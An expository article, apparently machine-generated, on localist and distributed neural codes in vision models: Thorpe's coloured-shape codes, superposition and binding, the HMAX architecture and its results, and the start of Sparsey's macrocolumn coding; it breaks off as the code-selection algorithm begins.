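# Localist and distributed feature codes in hierarchical vision models, and whether single units can be read

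## What localist and distributed codes are

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer model, represents what it perceives by the activity of its neurons. Neuroscientists call the rule that links patterns of activity to the things they represent a neural code. In a localist code, each thing has its own neuron. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many things. The code affects how many things a network can represent and how it builds complex representations out of simple ones. It also determines whether an observer can tell what the network is representing from the activity of a single neuron.

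Hierarchical vision models are made of layers of units. A unit is an artificial neuron that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into one number, its activation. The simplest units are either on or off, and switch on when the sum passes a threshold. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image. All the copies of one set of weights make up a channel, which counts as a single unit with one activation at each position.

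Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one below. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. A first-layer unit might have a receptive field a few pixels wide, while a second-layer unit has a larger one because it takes input from several neighbouring first-layer units. This lets a network build complex features from simple ones. A feature is a visual pattern that the model represents, such as a vertical edge, a corner or a dog's head. The same patch can contain an edge in one image and a curve in the next, so a model usually has many units that cover the same part of the input, which together are called a group.

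Rinkus (2016), in *SPARSEY®*, contrasts the two kinds of code within a single group of units, comparing localist models like HMAX, a family of layered models of the visual cortex, with Rinkus's own model, Sparsey. Suppose one group receives input from a patch of a dog's nose and detects a vertical edge, while a neighbouring group detects a horizontal one. In the localist model, one unit in each group represents the edge, and competition keeps the other units silent. In Sparsey, each edge activates a small set of units, and any unit in that set generally belongs to the sets for other features too. Rinkus calls this a sparse distributed code. In both models, the two edges together activate the representation of an upper-left corner in the next layer, which is one unit in the localist model and another set of units in Sparsey.

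Twelve units can represent twelve features if each feature has its own unit, or up to 220 if each feature is represented by a different set of three units. But each unit then belongs to 55 of those sets, so an observer who sees only that one unit is active can narrow the possibilities from 220 to 55.

### Two questions in one contrast

In Rinkus's localist group, every feature has a dedicated unit, and only one unit is active at a time (the one-active rule). The first condition can hold without the second. *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* (Spratling and Johnson, 2004) describes a small network with one unit for each letter of the alphabet. One unit responds when the network is shown a single letter, and two respond when it is shown two letters. If codes were classified by the number of active units, this network would be local in the first case and distributed in the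 second, even though the network is the same and its units are dedicated in both cases. A winner-take-all competition, which leaves only one unit active, would impose the one-active rule but make the network worse, because it could then report only one of the two letters.

A distributed code must let several units be active together, whereas a localist code may or may not. If two features share an on/off unit and only one unit can be active at a time, both features produce the same activity and no reader can tell them apart.

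Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, measures how many units are active with the activity ratio, the fraction of units active at any one time. The ratio is lowest when only one unit is active, as with the letter keys of a computer keyboard. In a dense code, about half the units are active for each item. Földiák's example is ASCII, a binary code for characters. Sparse codes have low activity ratios, though not the lowest.

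Two codes can have the same activity ratio but differ in what their units mean, and Földiák considers this difference much more significant than the ratio. One code might assign each item a random subset of units, while another might assign each unit a meaningful property and represent an item by the properties it has. An observer can learn only whether a particular item is present from the random code, but can also see how two items are alike from the code based on properties. The second code also lets the network handle a new item by its known properties. Such a code, which represents an item by combining units for independent properties, is called compositional.

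Whether a code is localist also depends on what it is meant to represent. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, discuss a well-known model of reading that has one layer of units for letters at each position and another for words. When the model is given the word "time", four letter units become active, and each of them also serves other words. The letter layer is thus localist with respect to letters and distributed with respect to words. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, concludes that the two terms make a poor taxonomy of neural codes, which seems fair on this evidence. They are still usable if one lists the features being represented and reports the number of active units separately.

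### Sixteen coloured shapes in four codes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised four example codes that illustrate these distinctions. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah sorts them in a new way in an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023). The codes represent sixteen objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. Here the colours are red, blue, black and white, and the shapes are circle, square, triangle and star. Every unit is either on or off.

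Thorpe's local code has a separate unit for each combination, such as red circles or red squares. It uses sixteen units, and each object activates one of them.

The semi-local code has four colour units and four shape units. A red circle activates two of the eight, "red" and "circle". The code is compositional, and it is localist for colours and shapes but distributed for whole objects, just as the letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words.

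At the far end, the highly distributed code is a dense code that uses only four units. Four on/off units have sixteen patterns, one for each object. On average two units are active, but the number ranges from none to four, so one object has a code in which all four units are off. Because every pattern is taken, a network that also had to represent an empty scene would need a fifth unit.

The semi-distributed code uses separate units for colour and shape, as the semi-local code does, but it represents the four colours with fewer than four units, and likewise the four shapes. In Olah's example, units A and B together stand for one colour, and D and E together stand for square. Two units per property would give the same total as the dense code, four, so the case in between has three per property and six in all. One assignment that fits represents red with A alone, blue with A and B, black with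 B and C, and white with C alone. Circle is D, square is D and E, triangle is E and F, and star is F. A blue square then activates A, B, D and E.

| Code | Units | Active for one object | Average activity ratio | On/off patterns available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 1/16 | 65,536 |
| Semi-local (compositional) | 8 | 2 | 1/4 | 256 |
| Semi-distributed, as assigned above | 6 | 2 to 4, average 3 | 1/2 | 64 |
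| Highly distributed (dense) | 4 | 0 to 4, average 2 | 1/2 | 16 |

The differences in size grow quickly with the number of properties. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the local code needs 1,000 units, the semi-local code 30 and the dense code 10. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton illustrates the difficulty for localist codes by asking whether the network has a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen and, if so, whether someone set it aside in advance or the network creates it on the fly.

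### What a later unit can select

A code is useful only if the next layer can compute something from it. In the simplest case, a later unit takes a weighted sum of the units below and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Olah asks which sets of objects a later unit can pick out this way, and the answers differ sharply between the codes.

With the local code, it is easy to make a later unit respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. The later unit gives a weight of 1 to the black-circle and white-triangle units and 0 to every other unit, and its threshold is one half. The same method works for all 65,536 possible sets of objects.

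In the semi-local code it is impossible. Write *black*, *white*, *circle* and *triangle* for the weights that the later unit gives to those four units, and *t* for its threshold. The other four units are silent for all the objects in question and contribute nothing. The later unit then has to satisfy four inequalities:

- *black* + *circle* > *t* (respond to black circles)
- *white* + *triangle* > *t* (respond to white triangles)
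- *black* + *triangle* ≤ *t* (ignore black triangles)
- *white* + *circle* ≤ *t* (ignore white circles)

Adding the two conditions for responding shows that the four weights must sum to more than 2*t*, but adding the two conditions for ignoring shows that they must sum to at most 2*t*. No choice of weights and threshold can therefore satisfy all four conditions.

This limit applies only to a single weighted sum. With an extra layer, a unit with weights of 1 on "black" and "circle" and a threshold of 1.5 responds only to black circles, a second unit can do the same for white triangles, and a third can respond to either. The first two units are units of the local code. The semi-local code uses fewer units because it leaves out conjunctions, so a network that needs a particular conjunction has to compute it in a later layer.

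The semi-local code does allow the selection of any colour, any shape, any set of colours or any single object. It also helps with learning, because whatever a later unit learns about "black" applies at once to black stars, even if the network has never been shown one. Földiák notes that a purely local code does not generalise this way, because learning about one item changes nothing for any other.

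In the semi-distributed code, a weighted sum can still isolate blue, because A + B is 2 for blue, 1 for red or black and 0 for white, so a threshold of 1.5 works. But under the assignment above, no weighted sum can separate red and black from blue and white. Red (A) and black (B and C) together use each colour unit once, and so do blue (A and B) and white (C), so the four inequalities again contradict each other.

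In the dense code, a later unit usually cannot detect even a single colour in one step. The code's sixteen patterns are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and each colour is a set of four corners. One weighted sum can separate four corners from the other twelve only if they form a square face of the cube (24 sets) or consist of a corner and three of its neighbours (64 sets). Only 88 of the 1,820 possible sets qualify, about 5 per cent, so whether a unit can detect "red" depends on which patterns the red objects happen to have. A later unit can always detect a single object in one step, by giving positive weights to the units that should be on and negative weights to those that should be off.

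Researchers often test for a feature by fitting such a weighted sum to a network's activity, a method called linear probing. Olah points out that a probe for "red" would succeed on the local code because it would add up the four units for red objects. Yet the local code has no unit for red, and Olah does not think it should count as having a "red" feature. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not whether the network represents redness as a single feature.

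### Two objects at once

When a scene contains more than one object, the semi-local code can lose track of which features belong together, a problem called the binding ambiguity. A red circle and a blue square activate the units "red", "blue", "circle" and "square". A blue circle and a red square activate the same four units. The two scenes produce identical activity, so no number of further layers can recover which colour goes with which shape.

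The problem arises when a code represents colour and shape separately and the image contains a second object. Shared units don't cause it, since every colour and every shape has its own unit. The local code avoids it because "red circle" and "blue square" have different units from "blue circle" and "red square". A semi-local code could also avoid it if it had a separate copy of its eight units for each position in the image, as long as the two objects never fell within the same receptive field.

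Shared units can also cause confusion when a scene contains more than one object. Suppose that in the dense code one object has the pattern 1100 and another has 0110. If both are present and every unit that is active in either pattern switches on, the result is 1110, which is the code of a third object that is not there. Földiák calls these unwanted readings "ghost" items. According to Földiák, a local code can represent an unlimited number of items at the same time, a sparse code several, and a dense code only one.

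In a trained network both causes may operate. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of models that link images to text, starts from the hypothesis that shared neurons cause binding errors. If the same neuron fires for both "red" and "square", the model might mistake a red circle for a green square. This may well happen, but the semi-local code shows that removing every shared unit would not by itself eliminate binding errors. How networks join features into relations is a wider question. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) surveys the mechanisms that researchers have proposed and argues that the success of describing networks as sums of feature vectors remains incomplete without an answer to that question.

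### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that the four codes in the table do not form a single scale, even though the number of units falls and the activity ratio rises towards the bottom. The semi-local and dense codes both use fewer units than the local code, but by different means. The semi-local code replaces the sixteen combinations with eight features that combine, which Olah calls composition. The dense code keeps the sixteen combinations as its features and represents them with four units. This is superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, so that features overlap on the same units.

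Olah's central claim is that the two strategies compete for the same space, because patterns used for combinations of features are not available for further features. Eight on/off units have 256 possible patterns. If a network must be able to represent its features in every possible combination, *n* features need 2ⁿ patterns, so eight units can hold at most eight features. If only one feature is ever present at a time, each feature needs only one pattern, so the same eight units can hold 255 features, with one pattern left to represent the absence of any feature.

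*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which Olah's note follows up, gives a biological example of each extreme. Some neurons encode how fine or coarse the detail in an image patch is. They must cope with visual noise, which contains every scale of detail at once, so they need a code without overlap. An animal choosing among widely spaced targets can reach for only one at a time, so a code for its reaches could tolerate extreme superposition.

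Most real features fall between these extremes, so the two strategies mix. If no more than two features ever occur together, eight units have enough patterns for 22 features. There is one way to have none, 22 ways to have one and 231 ways to have two, which makes 254 combinations, and eight units have 256 patterns. If three features can occur together, the limit drops to 11. Olah describes the combinations that never or hardly ever occur as "holes" in the space of patterns, which a network can use for other features. Thorpe's semi-distributed code does this on a small scale. No object is both red and blue, so the semi-local code leaves 240 of its 256 patterns unused when it represents one object at a time. The semi-distributed code puts the colours in superposition because they exclude one another, does the same with the shapes, and still lets any colour combine with any shape.

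Counting activity patterns shows how much a code could hold, but whether its features can be recovered depends on the decoder, the procedure that reads them from activity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a small example with graded activations. One unit stores two features, the first raising its activation and the second lowering it. The decoder reads a positive activation as the first feature and the size of a negative activation as the second. It makes errors only when both features are present, so its accuracy approaches perfect as the features become rarer. This requires a decoder that can cut off at zero. A linear decoder can only scale the activation and add a constant, and even the best one never explains more than half the variance of each feature. Linear decoders are also at a disadvantage when there are many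 features. To recover every combination of *k* simultaneous features, a single linear map needs a number of units that grows nearly with the square of *k*, whereas a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can do so with a number roughly proportional to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if some linear decoder can recover it to a set accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if none can.

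With graded activations, units can also be hard to read without any superposition. For example, one unit might carry the sum of two features and a second unit the first feature minus the second. Each unit then responds to both features, and is polysemantic if the features are unrelated. Yet there are only two features on two units, and half the sum of the two activations gives back the first feature exactly. The features still point in perpendicular directions, but those directions no longer line up with the units. Olah sets this case aside as a trivial kind of distribution because a rotation undoes it, but an observer with access to only one unit cannot apply that rotation. A unit that responds to several unrelated things may be a sign of superposition, which networks can acquire in training, but it may equally be one axis of a rotated code with enough dimensions for all its features.

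### What an observer learns from one active unit

Suppose an observer knows the code and knows that the scene contains one of the sixteen objects, but can see only one unit, which is on.

In the local code, if the unit for red circles is active, the object is a red circle. But fifteen of the sixteen units are inactive for any given object, so an observer who reads only one unit will usually find it inactive, which rules out just one possibility.

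In the semi-local code, an active "red" unit leaves four candidates: the red circle, square, triangle and star. The observer knows less about which object is present than with the local code, but knows that it is red, whatever the other seven units are doing. A unit is readable if an observer can tell from its activity alone which feature is present. By that standard, the units of the semi-local code are as readable as those of the local code, though the features an observer can read from them differ. In a scene with several objects, an observer can still tell from the active "red" unit that something is red, but not which object it is.

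In the semi-distributed code, an active unit A means that the object is red or blue, which leaves eight candidates. The observer can still put this finding into words, but A alone does not identify a feature. The observer would also need to check unit B, which is off for red and on for blue, to determine the colour.

In the dense code, each unit is on in half of the sixteen patterns, so an active unit leaves eight candidates, just as unit A does. But if the objects received their patterns at random, those eight might include a red circle, a white star and two of the black shapes, and have no property in common that the other eight lack. The observer could then specify the group only by listing its members. A second unit would cut the list to four, a third would cut it to two, and a fourth would identify the object.

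## How HMAX builds features from dedicated units

Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio introduced HMAX in 1999 to explain how the visual cortex recognises objects. The model extends a 1962 proposal by the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. A simple cell responds to a bar of one orientation in one place, while a complex cell responds to such a bar anywhere within a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives input from several simple cells with neighbouring receptive fields. HMAX repeats this arrangement until it reaches units that respond to whole objects. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) describes HMAX as a seminal early model, and *Improving VisNet for Object Recognition* (2025) uses it as a baseline for newer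 models.

In a model of this kind, a unit for one face should ignore other faces but keep responding when that face moves or appears larger. HMAX handles these conflicting demands in separate layers. In the S layers (for "simple"), each unit combines different features into a more complex one, roughly like a logical AND. In the C layers (for "complex"), each unit pools copies of a single feature at different positions and sizes, roughly like a logical OR.

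### From edges to whole objects

The 1999 model takes an image of 160 by 160 pixels. Its first layer, S1, consists of edge filters in four orientations and twelve sizes, with copies at closely spaced positions. Each S1 unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels in its receptive field and drops the sign:

*s* = |*w* · *I*|

Here *w* stands for the weights and *I* for the image patch. Because the formula discards the sign, a dark-to-light edge produces the same response as a light-to-dark edge.

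Each C1 unit receives input from S1 units of one orientation, in all twelve sizes and across an area of eight by eight pixels. Its activation is the largest of its inputs:

*c* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

If a vertical edge moves by a few pixels, a different S1 unit becomes the strongest, but the C1 unit's activation hardly changes.

An S2 unit combines two C1 units that cover the same part of the image but have different orientations. Four orientations make six pairs, so there are six S2 features. If *a* and *b* are the activations of the two C1 units, the S2 unit's response is

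exp(−[(*a* − 1)² + (*b* − 1)²] / 2)

This is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped function, with its peak where *a* and *b* both equal 1. Take the S2 unit for a vertical and a horizontal edge, and suppose that each C1 activation runs from 0 for no edge to 1 for a perfect one:

- With both edges present, the response is exp(0) = 1.0.
- With only one edge present, it is exp(−1/2), or about 0.61.
- With neither edge present, it is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

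Only the unit's peak response corresponds to a single input pattern. A response of 0.61 can come from either of the two edges alone. Two edges at half strength give 0.78, and so does one edge at full strength with the other at 0.29. The unit is also never off, since it responds at 0.37 even to a blank patch.

The feature this S2 unit detects is less specific than a corner. The C1 units discard the exact positions of the edges, so an upper-left corner, a lower-right corner, a T and a cross can all drive the S2 unit to the same value.

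Each C2 unit takes the maximum over all the S2 units for one feature, wherever they are in the image. This gives six C2 units. Four more, one for each orientation, pool the C1 units directly. Together they reduce the image to a list of ten numbers, each giving the strength of the image's best match to one feature.

The view-tuned units at the top are the only units in the 1999 model that learn. Each one stores the C2 pattern produced by one view of one object, and its response falls off along another Gaussian as the current C2 pattern gets further from the stored one.

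### Why the maximum keeps features distinct

A C unit could have added up its inputs instead of taking their maximum. With either method, its response to a lone edge would stay the same wherever the edge appeared. The methods differ only when the image contains other things.

Suppose a C1 unit for vertical edges pools five S1 units. One clean vertical edge activates one of them fully and leaves the other four at 0, so the sum and the maximum are both 1. If a texture of slanted strokes instead activates all five at 0.2, the sum is still 1 but the maximum is 0.2. The maximum is near 1 only when at least one S1 unit has a good match, whereas five poor matches can also bring the sum to 1.

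Summing also fails when an object grows. A larger object excites more of the inputs, so the sum rises even if each input is fully tolerant to changes in size. The maximum stays about the same because it depends only on the best-matching input.

A C unit's activation doesn't show how many copies of a feature are in its receptive field or where they are. Two vertical edges, for example, produce the same activation as one. Riesenhuber and Poggio therefore recommended the maximum only for stages where different inputs may be responding to different objects, as happens with simple features. Near the top of the hierarchy, where each input responds to only one pattern, they preferred a weighted sum, which can combine several views of an object into a unit that responds to it from any angle.

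### Ten features and 256 features

Riesenhuber and Poggio tested the model on images of bent paperclips, which an earlier experiment had used with monkeys. They gave the model 21 view-tuned units, each tuned to one view of a different clip, and compared each unit's response to its own clip with its responses to 60 other clips. They counted a unit as tolerating a change if its own clip, after the change, still produced a stronger response than any of the 60.

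With ten C2 units, the view-tuned units tolerated, on average, a shift of 4.6 degrees of visual angle, a 2.1-octave range of sizes (a little over fourfold) and a rotation in depth of 30.9 degrees. Each unit had stored its clip at only one position and size, so its tolerance to changes in position and size came from the pooling below it.

Ten features were too few for a view-tuned unit to recognise its own clip reliably when a second clip was present. Riesenhuber and Poggio showed the model pairs of clips and tested whether the unit responded more strongly to the pair that included its own clip than to the other clip. It did in only 40 per cent of cases.

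They then built a version with 256 features. Each S2 unit receives input from four neighbouring C1 units in a two-by-two square, and each of the four can have any of four orientations, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations. The square preserves some of the geometry that the six pairs had lost. An S2 unit can now be tuned to a horizontal edge at the upper right and a vertical one at the lower left, which matches an upper-left corner but not a lower-right one. Each view-tuned unit received input only from the 40 C2 units that its own clip excited most. With these changes, recognition beside a second clip rose to 90 per cent.

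The choice of inputs matters because adding a second clip can change some C2 activations and not others. Suppose the unit's own clip produces activations of 0.9 and 0.4 for two features, and another clip produces 0.5 and 0.8. When both are shown, taking the maximum gives roughly 0.9 and 0.8. The second value has doubled and no longer fits the stored pattern, but a view-tuned unit that receives only the first feature is unaffected. The comparison between 40 and 90 per cent does not show how much of the gain came from this selection, because the larger version also had more features and pooled over different ranges.

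Because C2 units discard position, Riesenhuber and Poggio tested whether the model confuses an object with a jumble of its parts. They cut images of the preferred clips into 4, 16, 64 or 256 tiles and shuffled them. The view-tuned units' responses dropped steeply as the tiles became smaller. Shuffling breaks up the features that cross tile borders, and with a large set of overlapping features it is practically impossible to rearrange an image and preserve them all. The model can therefore be sensitive to the arrangement of parts without having any unit that represents it. Serre, Kouh and colleagues (2005) give the same explanation in *A Theory of Object Recognition* and acknowledge that no unit is wired to represent, for instance, the distance between the eyes in a face.

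### Learned templates

The original model performed poorly on large collections of photographs, where lighting, backgrounds and expressions vary. Serre and Riesenhuber (2004) also pointed out that the settings for its early layers had been only qualitative, and revised them to fit recordings from the primary visual cortex more closely. In their 2005 model, Serre and colleagues combined these revisions with additional S and C layers and a way for the S units to learn.

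The learning rule is simple. The model receives a photograph, and an S2 unit copies the activations of its C1 inputs into its weights. Those weights then serve as the unit's template. For an input pattern *x* and a stored template *w*, the response is

exp(−Σ(*x*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how closely the input has to match. The S2 formula of 1999 is a special case with two inputs, both stored values equal to 1 and σ = 1. In the learned version, each S2 unit has ten inputs, chosen at random from 36 candidates (four orientations at each of nine positions). The model places copies of every template across the whole image. It learns from 1,000 photographs that have nothing to do with any later task, and ends up with about 2,000 templates in each of its three learned S layers. Including all the copies, it has about 23 million units.

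Serre and colleagues also replaced both operations with versions that a circuit of neurons could plausibly compute. A C unit now has the activation

Σ*x*ⱼ^(*q*+1) / (*k* + Σ*x*ⱼ^*q*)

before a final function that limits its range, with *k* a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5 and *k* is negligible, the result is 0.75 for *q* = 0, which is just the average. It rises to 0.83 for *q* = 1 and 0.9 for *q* = 2, and approaches the maximum of 1 as *q* grows. So a real C unit may let weaker inputs pull its activation down a little.

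Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, compared how well people and a model of this design could decide whether a photograph contained an animal. People saw each of 1,200 photographs for 20 milliseconds. After a 30-millisecond gap, they saw a pattern of visual noise meant to block feedback from higher areas of the brain. People answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and the model 82 per cent. The two also tended to make the same mistakes. When the noise came more than 80 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, people did better than the model.

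In this model, the top units, called S4, serve as the view-tuned units. There are about 150, each storing the pattern from one training photograph. A single output unit sums their activations using learned weights, and a positive total means "animal".

### Whether only one unit is active

Rinkus describes every published version of HMAX as localist, by which he means that it has dedicated units and follows the one-active rule. HMAX has dedicated units if its templates count as the features. Each S2 unit has one template, and each C2 unit pools copies of one template, so both kinds of unit have a fixed meaning. In the 1999 model that meaning is easy to put into words, such as "vertical and horizontal edges together". A learned template is a fragment of a photograph, so an observer can point to the fragment but may have no word for it. The learned set is also redundant, and a corner in a new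 image will partly match many fragments. The code is therefore localist for templates but not necessarily for corners.

HMAX's maximum does not enforce the one-active rule, although Rinkus gives it as an example of the competition behind that rule. Rinkus's drawing of the localist model, adapted from the 2005 work, does follow the rule. In HMAX, the inputs to the maximum are copies of the same feature. Serre and colleagues state that they take no maximum over orientations, so the C1 layer keeps a separate map for each of the four orientations. *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion*, which runs HMAX on a visual illusion, also describes the pool as cells that share a feature. Taking the maximum also does not silence the weaker inputs, since in the equations the S1 units keep their activations and the C1 unit uses only the largest.

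A competition that allowed only one active orientation at a time would conflict with the S2 calculation. In the ten-feature version, an S2 unit reaches 1.0 only if two C1 units for the same part of the image are both fully active. If only one could be active, the other input would be 0 and no S2 unit could exceed 0.61, so the model could not signal the conjunctions it was built to find. The 256-feature version is closer to Rinkus's drawing, because each of an S2 unit's four inputs comes from a different position and one active orientation at each position would be enough. But its equations do not impose that limit either.

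At the C2 level, many units are normally active at once and to different degrees. In the ten-feature version, the six units that pool S2 features cannot fall below 0.37, so if any nonzero response counts as active, all six are active for every image, including a blank one.

Rinkus's reading has some basis. Riesenhuber and Poggio thought the brain most likely computes the maximum through inhibition between neurons in the same layer, and Serre and colleagues note that their softened maximum can behave like a winner-take-all competition under some settings. Some later versions also add competition. In *Multiclass Object Recognition with Sparse, Localized Features*, Mutch and Lowe add simple forms of lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours. *Petri Net Description of Biological Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping* (2026) presents a toy HMAX circuit for a two-by-two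 pixel grid, in which units for horizontal and vertical lines inhibit each other. These features do compete, though the paper calls the competition a soft winner-take-all and gives its purpose as stopping the circuit from continuing to detect the previous pattern.

Describing HMAX as having one active unit per group is therefore an idealisation. Rinkus's main contrast still holds, because it depends on whether features share units, but the idealisation makes the localist code in HMAX look simpler than it is.

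### The sparse version of 2014

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Sparsity-Regularized HMAX for Visual Recognition*, altered the S layers so that only a few units would be active at a time. Their main method, sparse coding, treats each patch *x* as a sum of learned patterns *b*ᵢ, each multiplied by the activation *a*ᵢ of its own unit. It chooses the activations that minimise

‖*x* − Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ‖² + λΣ|*a*ᵢ|

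The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch, and the second penalises activity. A larger λ leaves fewer units active.

Sparse coding makes features compete, which the original HMAX equations do not. Suppose two units have very similar patterns and a patch matches the first exactly. In the original HMAX, both units respond strongly. In sparse coding, the first unit can account for the patch alone, so activating the second would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The second unit stays at 0 even though its pattern is nearly present, so a response of 0 shows only that other units have accounted for the patch.

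The resulting code still does not follow the one-active rule. Representing a patch usually takes several patterns, so a few units are active together, and their activations can be positive or negative. Hu and colleagues pooled the absolute values of these responses for classification, so a C unit's activation does not show whether its pattern or the reverse was present.

Some of the high-level units were selective for recognisable things. Hu and colleagues trained a model with 160 units in its third S layer on unlabelled pictures from 13 categories, which were ten individual people plus cars, elephants and ibises. They labelled each unit with the category it separated best from the rest on the training images. For each new picture, they took the label of the most active unit as the answer, and it was correct 84.91 per cent of the time. They give chance as 7.69 per cent, or one in 13, but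 the categories were uneven in size, so a better baseline is always answering "car", which would have been right for about 26 per cent of the test pictures.

Although the answer comes from one unit, an observer has to compare all 160 to find the most active one. The experimenters also needed labelled pictures to assign each unit its label.

Selective units were much rarer in a harder test. Hu and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 varied pictures, about a tenth of which showed faces, and only a few of its 400 top units distinguished faces from other images better than chance. A model with 160 units had none, but at least one appeared when the share of faces rose to 30 per cent. Whether a feature got its own unit therefore depended on how common it was and how many units were available.

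Good classification did not require meaningful templates either. When Hu and colleagues replaced the learned S2 patterns with random fragments but kept the sparse coding of each new image, accuracy on a standard set of photographs in about 100 categories stayed about the same. When they used the same fragments with the original distance-based response, accuracy fell nearly to the level of earlier HMAX models. The gain came mostly from the sparse coding, which represents each patch as a combination of units, and the classifier used all of the units' activations together.

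### What single units and whole patterns reveal

An S2 unit is readable when its response is near its peak, because its template then matches the image at a known position and roughly known size. Intermediate responses are harder to interpret, as the calculation with two edges showed. An observer has to know the unit's formula to tell a partial match from the response to a blank patch.

When a C2 unit responds near its peak, its template is present somewhere in the image. In *Object Recognition with Features Inspired by Visual Cortex*, Serre, Wolf and Poggio describe such features as combinations of edge detectors, over neighbouring positions and several orientations, that tolerate changes in position and size. This tolerance can hide differences obvious to a person. Serre and colleagues showed the 2005 model a continuous line and a broken one with the same number of white pixels. For one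 setting of the gaps, 1,630 of the 2,000 C2 units responded identically to both lines, and most of the other 370 responded more strongly to the continuous one. Someone reading a single C2 unit would therefore probably miss the break, but could detect it from all 2,000.

Object identity also depends on the full set of units. Serre and colleagues recorded the model's responses to 77 objects in eight categories, such as toys, vehicles and human faces. They trained a linear classifier on randomly chosen C2 units, with each object at one size and position, and tested it on the same objects at other sizes and positions. With 100 units, its accuracy was above 70 per cent, against 12.5 per cent by chance. The same method was about as accurate with neurons from monkey temporal cortex. With units from the model's first layer, accuracy was little better than chance.

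Further results show that the C2 layer is distributed with respect to objects. The classifier still worked well after Serre and colleagues removed a substantial fraction of the units at random, so no single unit was indispensable. It did much worse when they replaced the eight categories with random groups of pictures, which suggests that similar objects produce similar C2 patterns. They also estimate that the number of objects a classifier can distinguish at a given accuracy grows roughly exponentially with the number of units, whereas in a local code it grows only in proportion.

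A view-tuned unit is easier to read because it has already compared the whole C2 pattern with a stored one. If its response is stronger than any other object produces, its preferred view is probably present. But five of the 21 view-tuned units in the 1999 model also responded to a near mirror image of their clip, which a thin wire produces when it turns through 180 degrees. A weak response is also poor evidence that the object is absent, because a second object can make the C2 pattern less like the stored one. The output unit in the 2007 model can be read as "animal", with 82 per cent accuracy, because it was trained to detect animals. Each of the 150 units below it represents a particular photograph, and the decision depends on their weighted sum.

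Even with the complete C2 pattern, a classifier has trouble identifying several objects at once. Serre and colleagues placed two of the 77 objects in each image and trained the classifier on such pairs. It correctly named the category of at least one object in more than 80 per cent of cases, and both categories in almost 40 per cent, against about 4 per cent by chance. It identified both individual objects in almost 8 per cent of cases, against 0.03 per cent by chance.

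## How Sparsey builds features from sets of cells

Each HMAX unit has its own template, but Sparsey represents a feature with a set of units. It forms this set when the feature first appears in the input. Rinkus calls the units cells, because they correspond to neurons, and calls a group of them a mac. This is short for macrocolumn, a patch of cortex a few tenths of a millimetre across.

### One winner in each minicolumn

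A mac consists of *Q* minicolumns, each with *K* cells that are either on or off. Whenever the mac is active, exactly one cell is on in each minicolumn, so every code has *Q* active cells rather than one. All the cells in a mac take input from the same part of the layer below, so the mac has a single receptive field.

Real macrocolumns have roughly 70 minicolumns, each with about 20 neurons of the relevant type. In *A cortical sparse distributed coding model linking mini- and macrocolumn-scale functionality*, Rinkus (2010) proposes that a minicolumn's function is to keep the code sparse by allowing only one of its neurons to be active at a time. An earlier suggestion was that the neurons of a minicolumn are grouped because they all respond to the same thing, such as an edge of one orientation, but Rinkus objects that in many areas of the cortex they respond to quite different things.

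The example network in that paper has four minicolumns of three cells. Each minicolumn has one winner, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible codes. A mac with *Q* minicolumns of *K* cells has *K*^*Q* codes, while a localist group of the same size has *Q* × *K*, or 12 in this case. Without minicolumns, any four of the 12 cells could form a code, which would allow 495. Dividing the cells into minicolumns rules out most of these, but it guarantees four winners using only local competition.

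Two codes can share any number of cells from none to *Q*. Each of the 81 codes shares three cells with 8 others, two with 24, one with 32 and none with 16. Sparsey uses this overlap to represent similarity. In a localist group with one active unit, different codes never overlap, so the code for a vertical edge is no closer to the code for a slightly tilted edge than to the code for a horizontal one.

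A mac can't use all its codes, because they share weights. In the 2010 model, every weight starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 the first time its input unit and its cell are active together. The example network has 144 weights, connecting 12 input units to 12 cells. Storing an input with five active units changes at most 20 of them. If inputs and codes were random, on average 53 per cent of the weights would be 1 after five inputs, 78 per cent after ten and 95 per cent after twenty. Once all the weights are 1, every cell receives the full input whichever input units are active, and the stored codes are lost. This would happen long before the network had used all 81 codes.

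Rinkus accepts that the usable codes are probably a "vanishingly small fraction" of the total, but notes that the total for a real macrocolumn is 20⁷⁰, or about 10⁹¹, so even a tiny fraction could be a large number. That total is a poor guide to capacity, however, because the weights set the limit, and for a given input their number grows only in proportion to *Q* × *K*.

To prevent saturation, a mac stops learning once the share of its weights in use passes a threshold, and its set of features is then fixed. Rinkus expects the lowest macs to freeze first and compares this to critical periods in early life, after which parts of an animal's sensory cortex change much less. In later versions of Sparsey, a weight also decays unless the two cells it connects are active together again within a certain time, so the effects of chance coincidences tend to fade.

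### How a mac chooses its code

A familiar input should reactivate the code it had before, a completely new input should get a new code, and an input in between should get a code that partly overlaps an old one. Sparsey achieves this by choosing winners more randomly when the input is less familiar. The 2010 version of the code selection algorithm has eight steps:

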